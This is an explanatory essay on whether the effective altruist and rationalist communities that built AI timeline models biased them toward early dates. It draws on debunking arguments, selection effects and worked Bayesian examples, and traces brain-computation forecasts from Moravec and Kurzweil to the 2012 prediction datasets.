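# Did the Communities That Built AI Timeline Models Shape Their Results?

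## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about computing power, spending and research progress to forecast when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level. Several of the best-known models came from a small group of connected organisations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced one in 2020 based on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her colleague Tom Davidson followed in 2023 with a model of how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating all of it. The research group Epoch AI has built others.

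Some critics say that the people who built these models already expected powerful AI soon, and that this expectation led the models to give early dates. Other critics say the same models put the date too late.

### The claim in its critics' words

The broadest version of the claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the place artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, has taken in policy debate. They argue that the debate starts from a guess that AGI will exist with some probability, and that this guess then "becomes the given assumption" that every other policy has to fit around. They would rather treat AGI as one possible outcome that a society may promote or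 avoid.

They think using numbers makes this worse. Expected utility theory works best with frequencies from repeated trials, like coin flips, but a probability of human-level AI by 2030 is a personal judgment. They call presenting such judgments as mathematics "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor". When the probability is multiplied by the size of the outcome, a 1% chance of something that would affect all future generations outweighs any harm confined to the present.

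Loi and colleagues also examine funding. They put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI alignment research at $336 million, and they describe how one of its fellowships placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. But they don't mention Cotra's model, Davidson's or Epoch AI, or examine how any timeline model reached its date. Their paper is an argument about a style of reasoning and the people who fund it. They say they take long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods on their own terms.

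In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the forecasters more directly, though they were writing about the probability of human extinction, not about dates. They point to a strong overlap between the forecasting community and effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belongs. They say any bias would come from who takes up forecasting, since people worried about AI have more reason to, and that the overlap does not make any individual forecaster biased. Because little evidence arrives that could change anybody's mind, they suspect that forecasts are "strongly influenced by the priors", or earlier beliefs, that people bring to them.

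One of their complaints does apply directly to the timeline models. Several works assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how much computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the ones behind estimates of asteroid impacts.

Effective altruists have made the charge too. In a late 2025 post on the movement's online forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one of them asked how people who began by measuring the cost-effectiveness of charities came to "accept eschatological arguments based on fake graphs and gut intuition". The writer wanted everyone in the movement to question how they had formed their views on AGI, including those who know little about it and trust that the community is probably right. Another post on the forum,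 *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, suggests how that trust could mislead people even if no one is dishonest. People repeat a startlingly early date more readily than a date in the next century, and they hear most forecasts from their own social circle, so anyone who averages the forecasts they hear will expect AGI too early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made the opposite criticism of Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), calling its forecast dates too late and its beliefs "invalidly arrived-at".

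### Four statements that can be checked separately

None of these writers sets out a complete case against a particular timeline model. Their complaints about early dates do fit together into one argument, though, with four steps:

1. The widely used models came from one community.
2. Its members already expected powerful AI soon when they built the models.
3. That expectation shaped the choices they made while modelling.
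4. The results are therefore less reliable.

Any of the first three could be true on its own, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Common origin can mostly be established from names and employers. The main list of timelines work in *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) has five items by three people: Cotra's model, three reports by Davidson, and Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. On the same page, Open Philanthropy says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. A shared employer shows that the models have a common origin, but not how similar their makers' opinions were.

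The evidence for prior expectations is writing that predates the model. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, argued in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. That was four years before Cotra's report. The order matters because a forecast stated after a model appears may result from it.

Influence on modelling choices is much harder to establish. It requires finding a choice that was open, such as which biological quantity to use or how fast to assume chip prices will fall, and working out whether the chosen option moved the date earlier or later. There should also be some reason to think that a modeller with other expectations would have chosen differently. Choices that moved the date later would count against the claim, at least in its usual form.

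The statement about reliability needs to include the direction of the error, and preferably its size. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies predictions about AI, estimates both for a related case. It reports a large disparity between the predictions of AI researchers and those of researchers who work on AGI in particular, and concludes that selection probably makes both groups' predictions too early, "by roughly decades". That estimate is for dates stated by people. A model with published inputs is somewhat different, since a sceptical reader can change the inputs and run it again.

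### The organisations

Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, is a movement of people who try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Loi and colleagues define it more critically, as an evidence-based approach to doing good that usually comes with "a narrow view of human reason". The movement overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site about clear thinking that Yudkowsky started in 2009. In 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and later worked on how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe.

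Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described it as "a big effective altruist foundation" with $20 billion, and guessed that this was the majority of the money in AI safety. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

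Open Philanthropy has given grants to much of this network, including MIRI and Epoch AI, which started in 2022 and collects data on trends in computing power, algorithms and AI performance. Another grantee, the Alignment Research Center, housed the team that became METR, an independent organization since 2023. METR measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own.

### Timelines, medians and tails

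These groups use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. A tail probability is the chance of arrival far from the median, such as decades before it.

Open Philanthropy's forecasts usually concern transformative AI, which means AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's report makes this measurable in a passage that a commenter quotes below Yudkowsky's post. Growth in the world economy rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, and Cotra's definition requires another tenfold rise. The economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to bring growth to 20–30%, supposing that people used it everywhere it was profitable. Raising growth from 2.5% to 25% a year would cut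 the time an economy takes to double from 28 years to a little over three.

Models like Cotra's measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training a large AI model takes so many FLOP that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The training requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with a given year's algorithms.

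An invented forecast, made in 2020, shows how these pieces produce a date. Suppose that the largest training run anyone can afford in 2020 is 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms together are worth one more order of magnitude every five years. If the training requirement with 2020 algorithms is 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap is six orders of magnitude, and developers close it in 30 years, in 2050. But nobody knows the requirement, so the forecaster spreads her probability over several values:

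| Training requirement (FLOP) | Probability of this value | Year developers can afford it | Total probability by that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 15% | 2035 | 15% |
| 10²⁹ | 20% | 2045 | 35% |
| 10³⁰ | 25% | 2050 | 60% |
| 10³² | 20% | 2060 | 80% |
| 10³⁶ | 20% | 2080 | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in 2050, so the median is 2050. The chance by 2036 is 15%, because a requirement of 10²⁷, a thousand times lower than 10³⁰, brings the date forward by 15 years. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from 10³² to 10²⁷, the chance by 2036 rises to 25% but the median stays the same. A modelling choice can therefore change the near-term odds a good deal without changing the median.

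The same point holds for smooth distributions. A bell curve centred on 2050 gives about a 10% chance by 2036 if its standard deviation is 11 years, and about 18% if it is 15 years.

Real forecasts can be far more spread out than this. *Even after GPT-4* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used two descriptions of AGI. For machines that could do any task a human can do, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For machines that could do any occupation, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the medians are 69 years apart, so any comparison between two timelines has to start by checking that they are about the same thing.

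### Two meanings of "short timelines"

People use "short timelines" in two senses. The strong sense is a median within about 15 years of the forecast, and the weak sense is a probability of at least 10% within 20 years.

According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Karnofsky's forecast as of 2021 was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He clearly had short timelines in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense, because his median was some 40 years away. Whether he "already expected AI soon" therefore depends on the definition, as it does for anyone with a wide distribution. The same is true of the survey of AI researchers. Its forecast for occupations has a median more than 90 years away, but it meets the weak definition because it gives a 10% chance within 14 years. By 2023, then, the weak sense was a poor way to tell this community apart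 from AI researchers in general.

Defenders tend to argue from the weak sense because they think it is enough to act on. The forum post about the AI bubble cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would scale up to AGI. One commenter replied that this result is easily compatible with a chance of 10% or more, which would be enough to justify the movement's work on AI. Others objected that people attach very different percentages to the word "unlikely", and one argued that even a true 10% would not settle the matter, since the money might do more against other catastrophes and some strategies pursued in the name of AI safety could increase the danger. Most of this exchange is about what a 10% chance would justify, whereas the original post attacked the belief that AGI is imminent.

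Loi and colleagues would object to the weak sense in particular. If a 1% chance of extinction already outranks every present concern, whether the right figure is 5% or 10% doesn't affect priorities, and a forecaster hardly needs a short median timeline to dominate the discussion.

Yudkowsky's dispute with Open Philanthropy involves the same ambiguity. He judged the organisation by Cotra's median of 2050. Someone defending it in the replies to his post pointed instead to what its staff did about the possibility that powerful AI would arrive within 20 years.

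## When the origin of a forecast counts as evidence about it

Even if an expectation of early AI did shape the models, critics still need a separate argument that this makes the results less reliable. Without one, they are judging a conclusion by its origin, which logicians usually treat as a mistake.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source, without looking at its content. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects it with the distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone came to hold a belief, and the context of justification, which is the support the belief has. Philosophers have widely accepted this distinction since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published *Experience and Prediction*. A chemist may get the structure of a molecule from a dream, and it is still right if the measurements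 confirm it.

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes arguments from testimony. A valid proof is still valid when a known liar presents it, and anyone can check it. But his record of lying matters when he reports what he saw last night, because the listener has little other evidence.

A timeline model combines deduction, measurement and judgment. The arithmetic gives the same date whoever does it, and some inputs, such as past chip prices, are measurements anyone can look up. But a model can also have dozens of inputs that its author estimates by judgment, such as how much computation a brain performs or how long chip prices will keep falling. For these, readers partly rely on the author's sense of what is reasonable. They also rely on the author to have included everything important, since publishing a date implies that the author knows of no omission that would change it much.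 Authors can reduce this reliance by giving reasons for each input, though few readers have the time or knowledge to check them all.

People also cite a forecast's origin to support it. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes a form of argument that reasons from the best explanation of why a belief exists to its likely truth. Applied to AI, the argument would be that careful people have studied the question for years and expect AI soon, and the best explanation is that the evidence supports this. Klement notes that genetic reasoning can also refute such arguments. Someone who recommends a model because of who built it has little reason to object when a critic offers another explanation for its builders' beliefs.

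### When an influence undermines a belief

Philosophers call the critic's reasoning a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes its usual form. If we learn that our belief in X comes from a process that would have led us to believe X whether or not X is true, we should abandon the belief. The paper's example is a person who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that they have a virus that causes this belief.

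Its first premise is demanding. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected only that prior beliefs strongly influence forecasts of AI risk, which leaves room for evidence to matter too. Such partial influences are also common. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

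Roger White, in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), doubted that such discoveries alone should weaken a belief. He thought the worry came down to disagreement, so Cohen should be troubled that intelligent, informed people think he is wrong. White also warned against requiring everyone to show, on grounds independent of a belief, that they are reliable about it, because hardly any belief would survive that requirement.

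Vavova answers the first point with the example of a dictator who has brainwashed everybody, so that nobody disagrees but the shared belief is still suspect. She answers the second with a weaker requirement, that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it.

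She illustrates this with an imagined experiment. Participants watch a short video, read some data, and leave convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell them that the video subliminally primed half of them to read the data in a particular way. A participant can't argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the group that wasn't primed. She has about a 50% chance of having misread the data, and she can't use her opinion of pet therapy to work out which group she was in.

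By this standard, a critic who objects to a timeline model because of its author's employer also needs some reason to think that people in that position misjudge this kind of evidence. The author can't cite the early date the model predicts to show that the community was right to expect one.

An early expectation may also rest on good evidence, in which case it isn't an irrelevant influence. If a modeller expects AI around 2050 and the model gives 2300, it is sensible to look for a mistake. But readers may then mistake the expectation and the model for two separate pieces of evidence, when the modeller has used the expectation to correct the model.

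### Who works on the question, which arguments spread, and which inputs authors choose

Expectations can filter forecasts when people decide whether to work on the question, when a community finds and spreads arguments, and when an author settles on values for the inputs.

The filter on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, can distort the published forecasts even if every forecaster is unbiased. Suppose a hundred competent people would honestly arrive at median dates spread evenly between 2035 and 2135, with an average of 2085. If only those with a median before 2060 find the question pressing enough to work on, the published average is about 2047.

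Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, described the filter on arguments in a 2023 essay. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. He was writing mainly about very high estimates of existential risk, though he also said he didn't think AGI was particularly likely to come soon.

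One of his Samotsvety colleagues explained how this could happen without any dishonesty. A person whose first reaction is that the case for AI risk is nonsense will usually do something else with their time. If pressed, they will probably give weak reasons, and believers will have good replies ready. With years of work, the same person might have built a much stronger case. The colleague compared believers in AI risk to Christian apologists, who outnumber their full-time opponents and so tend to look as if they are winning. The colleague also pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, had compiled similar stocks of answers to creationists.

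Sempere suspected social pressure too. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise their estimates of AI risk, and he thought the movement's leaders there might be treating arguments for shorter timelines as the rational ones. His evidence was mostly personal experience, including his time at a rationality camp for young people. He warned that he was largely reacting to a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held it.

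The longest reply came from someone who worked on research communications at MIRI. They thought the filter was real but minor, because people had been arguing about AI risk for decades. Even if one side puts in ten times the effort, that matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

The strength of this reply depends on how long people have worked on the question. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year of full-time work on one side finds half of that side's remaining arguments. After one year of work by believers and a tenth of a year by sceptics, believers have found 50% of their arguments and sceptics about 7% of theirs. After 50 years and five years, the figures are nearly 100% and 97%, so the imbalance has almost gone. The reply is therefore strongest for old questions, such as whether a very capable AI could be dangerous at all, and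 weaker for a model that has just introduced a new way of estimating dates. The MIRI employee also called reasoning about timelines "way more uncertain" than the case for high risk.

The employee also argued that the larger pressures pushed the other way. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their field is safe. Vavova would allow this kind of defence. She says that if Harvard's philosophers had been more charismatic than Oxford's, Cohen could have worried less about his own training. But the employee conceded that incentives within effective altruism had changed. Around 2010, its members had reasons to avoid a subject that sounded strange. By 2023, its leaders and big funders, including Open Philanthropy, were so worried about AI that others gained financially and socially by looking worried too. A model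 from 2020 falls between those dates, so its author's incentives are hard to infer from either.

Sempere replied that nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The employee had published a list of reasons to be less worried, and cited it as evidence that MIRI was not hiding counterarguments. Sempere said he had never thought it was. Medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and the problem could lie with the group even if every member was sincere.

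The employee also objected that the number of arguments a group makes can't be a reason to discount them. A sceptic can accuse believers of filtering if they argue mostly for their own view, or doubt that they hold that view if they argue equally for both sides. Sempere answered that proofs, empirical evidence and very compelling arguments would still move him, but weak or fuzzy arguments would move him much less. The employee said this seemed right. In a timeline model, that would mean trusting measured trends more or less as usual and being warier of judgments about brains.

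The filter on inputs works inside a single model. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that people fit their assessment of politically charged science, such as global warming, to what they already believe. The date of transformative AI is a different sort of subject, so this is only an analogy, but modelling makes it easy to do the same. A modeller sees the date change as she changes the inputs, and she rechecks her assumptions if the date looks absurd but stops if it looks about right.

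Small adjustments can add up. In the invented forecast from 2020, each tenfold change in the training requirement moved the date by five years. Suppose the requirement is the product of five inputs set by judgment, and the modeller halves each one. The requirement then falls by a factor of 32, or about one and a half orders of magnitude, which moves the date about seven and a half years earlier. No single halving would look odd if nobody knows the input to within a factor of ten.

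### How much a filtered report is worth

A simplified example shows how much such filtering should change a reader's mind. An honest process reports "AI soon is plausible" with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% and hears the report should move to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)).

Now suppose that 80% of the time the process returns the expected answer whatever the truth, and that it works without that bias the other 20% of the time. The probability of the report is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the claim is true, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if it is false. A reader who started at 50% should move only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.86), or about 53%.

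| How often the process returns the expected answer regardless | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Belief after the report, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 0.95 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 80% of the time | 0.98 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The bottom row is the case a full debunking argument describes. Even there, the reader goes back to 50% and no lower. The report would count as evidence against early AI only if the process produced it more often when the claim is false than when it is true, and an expectation of early AI doesn't have that effect.

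A report that goes against expectations is equally strong evidence whether it comes from the honest process or the biased one. The honest process fails to report "plausible" with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. For the biased process, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.14. Both pairs have a ratio of one to seven, so a reader who starts at 50% should drop to 12.5% in either case. A bias toward early dates therefore weakens an early forecast as evidence, but not a late one.

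Nobody knows the real figure that corresponds to the 80%, but some readers already make an allowance for it. An employee of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century near 5% and told Sempere that worries like his were part of the reason. The employee found the arguments of more worried experts persuasive, arrived at a middling probability, and then lowered the result, calling this "defer at a discount". As the employee noted, experts who expect a discount have a reason to state more extreme figures. A reader who has already applied the discount shouldn't apply it again on learning where the experts work.

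### Tests that the later history allows

Instead of guessing the discount, one can look for traces of the bias in the record.

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast shows that one person at Open Philanthropy had a belief about AI timelines before the model was built. The model could therefore have been fitted to that belief, but this doesn't show that it was. It also helps to know whether the model changed its author's mind. If an author expected one date, got another from the model and published it, that is some evidence that the expectation didn't determine the result.

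**Which way did the author's free choices move the forecast?** The choices should be compared with options that a reasonable person might have taken at the time, leaving out those that only look reasonable in hindsight. The list shouldn't come solely from the author, whose sensitivity analysis, which reruns the model with changed inputs, may leave out the values that sceptics prefer.

**Do outsiders with the same inputs differ?** If people with no ties to the community accept the same measured trends and reach similar dates, membership explains little. If they reach later dates, the next step is to find which judgment they disagree on. Neither result is conclusive. Outsiders have their own filters, as the MIRI employee said of machine-learning researchers, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they learned about the subject from the community.

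By 2026, some of the inputs can be compared with events. A bias toward early dates should have made estimates of training requirements too low or forecasts of progress too fast. Five independent inputs would all err toward early dates by luck only once in 32 times, but the inputs to one model are seldom independent, and a single surprise can throw several of them off together. Late errors are also hard to interpret, because a forecast biased toward early dates can still be too late. A modeller whose unbiased estimate would be 20 years too late may move it seven years earlier because she expects AI soon. Her forecast would then be 13 years too late, and correcting for her bias would make it less accurate.

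## Brain-computer comparisons from Moravec to the first online forecasters, 1988–2015

People were comparing computers with the human brain to forecast AI long before Cotra's 2020 report. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known early calculation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations a second to do a brain's work, and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed by 2030. Ten years later he redid the calculation with new numbers.

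### Moravec's sum

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second, which Moravec wrote as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

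The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, a million times too slow to match the human brain, and a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 end in 2037, 2027 or 2017, depending on which rate continues. Moravec said home computers would reach the required speed before 2030.

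That was the same date as in 1988, although his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold. The faster doubling in computing power per dollar is more than enough to offset that increase, and he published price and speed data for 150 computers. Both points count against the suspicion that he settled on the date first.

### Which way his choices pushed

Moravec could have chosen differently at several steps. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He based his date on a $1,000 machine instead, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person. This choice moved his date later by well over a decade.

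Moravec's use of brain volume was more contentious. The journal published an exchange in which Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, and several other readers questioned him. Anders Sandberg, who also commented, preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the requirement to 1 million to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this meant Moravec's figure was too small, but a smaller multiple means it was too large.) Sandberg also made a separate estimate of 10 billion MIPS from the connections between columns of cells in the cortex.

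Starting from 100 MIPS in 1997, these estimates lead to very different dates for a personal computer:

| Computing needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (neuron count, upper end) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, by volume) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg, cortical columns) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

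Moravec's figure is in the middle. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should favour using less space rather than fewer cells. He also admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, which would make his figure too high or too low.

Moravec was less careful in checking the result. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He said this supported his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times larger, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

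By Moravec's account, many long-time AI researchers outside his circle scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. He replied that AI had barely progressed from 1960 to 1990 because its programs were limited to machines of about 1 MIPS, and that chess, speech recognition and robot vision had improved once faster machines were available.

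Hanson, an economist, noticed a selection effect in this evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing speed limited progress there, and had gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress in the first set of fields is weak evidence about progress in the second. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but he thought computing power determined the pace of progress under existing conditions.

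### Kurzweil's version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to reach his estimate of the brain's computing power around 2020, because he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking. With a steady doubling every 18 months from 1997, the date would have been about 2038. His larger brain estimate pushed the date later, but his assumption about acceleration more than offset the delay. He derived the acceleration from a general law covering biological evolution, technology and computing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*,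 Armstrong and Sotala (2012) remarked that the main evidence for this law was Kurzweil's own expertise.

Kurzweil also treated the hardware and the intelligence separately. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date and used a slightly lower brain estimate of 10¹⁶. It gave 2045 as the date of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence and transforms human life.

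### The cost of finding the program

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it intelligent, and neither forecast includes the computation needed to find that program. Kurzweil allowed about nine years between the hardware and the Turing test, during which he expected neuroscientists to work out how the brain operates, but he was estimating research time rather than computation.

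Moravec knew that training a program could take more computing power than running it. He imagined factories training robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the computers the robots would carry, then copying the results into each robot. But he did not account for training in his forecast date.

When Hanson pressed him, Moravec said he was assuming a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of trial and error. He argued that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting the failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress. In his simple model, a thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, and computing power doubles yearly for the same money, so each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest get computers twice as fast, they reach that level in year 19. If only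 ten researchers remain, each using a $10 million machine, they reach it in year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

Hanson answered that a complete model would have to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He pointed out that if adding researchers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

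Moravec left out the computing power needed to find the program, which could be large. If the search took a thousand times the computing power he had allowed for, it would require ten more doublings, or 15 years at one every 18 months. But $20 million would buy 20,000 of his $1,000 machines, so a rich laboratory could pay for a search of that size without waiting. Leaving out the search made his forecast earlier, while insisting on a cheap computer made it later. Which effect was bigger depends on the size of the search, and he had no estimate of that.

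Cotra said her report was meant to fill this gap. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she said that older forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030, and that they gave too much probability to the 2020s because they underestimated the computation needed to find the program. She thought hers was the first thorough attempt at the question, though others might have discussed it briefly in public. Adding the computation for this search to Moravec's method can only move the date later. Anyone who says that Open Philanthropy built its model to produce early dates has to explain why the model includes it.

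### From a mailing list to LessWrong

Moravec's 1998 paper appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and in the 1990s many of them talked on the Extropians email list. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had given them a date to argue about when he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

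Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought Moravec's number into this discussion. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) used 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound and calculated its own upper bound of 10¹⁷ from the brain's neurons, synapses and signals. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Hanson, Sandberg and Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list.

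IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower bound by October 2005, about when Bostrom had predicted, but he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of it arriving by then below 50%.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the list that September. Finney thought that within a few decades computers would account for most of the combined computing power of humans and machines. Hanson complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism. Vinge thought the second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would happen, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of the software.

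Yudkowsky was on the list too. In a September 1999 message headed *Re: Singularity?*, he gave 2020 as the date AI researchers would succeed if he wasn't running things, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. The message contains no calculation. So a year before the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) opened, at least one of its founders expected powerful AI within about two decades.

LessWrong later took up the subject, and Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers about AI risk for the site in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median prediction of 2031 for the AGI researchers he asked and 2062 for the other AI researchers. Cotra told Filan that many effective altruists and rationalists had thought about the older brain-based forecasts, though plenty of people didn't take them seriously.

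### Two tests for bias

By 2012 people in this community were asking whether to trust such forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, used a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute. It contained 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala first tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts, using its own edited version of the data, found almost no correlation between forecasters' age and their predicted wait for AI (−0.017). If forecasters were fitting AI into their own lifetimes, older ones should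 have predicted clearly shorter waits.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also criticised forecasts that predict AI directly from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, because these work only if AI needs no new insight, which forecasters often didn't show.

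Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on an error, as both later agreed. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a stated argument. Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore in both groups. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

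Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts had already compared these groups. They removed duplicates, survey summaries and some data collected in a biased way, and added a few predictions, which left 65. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
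| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

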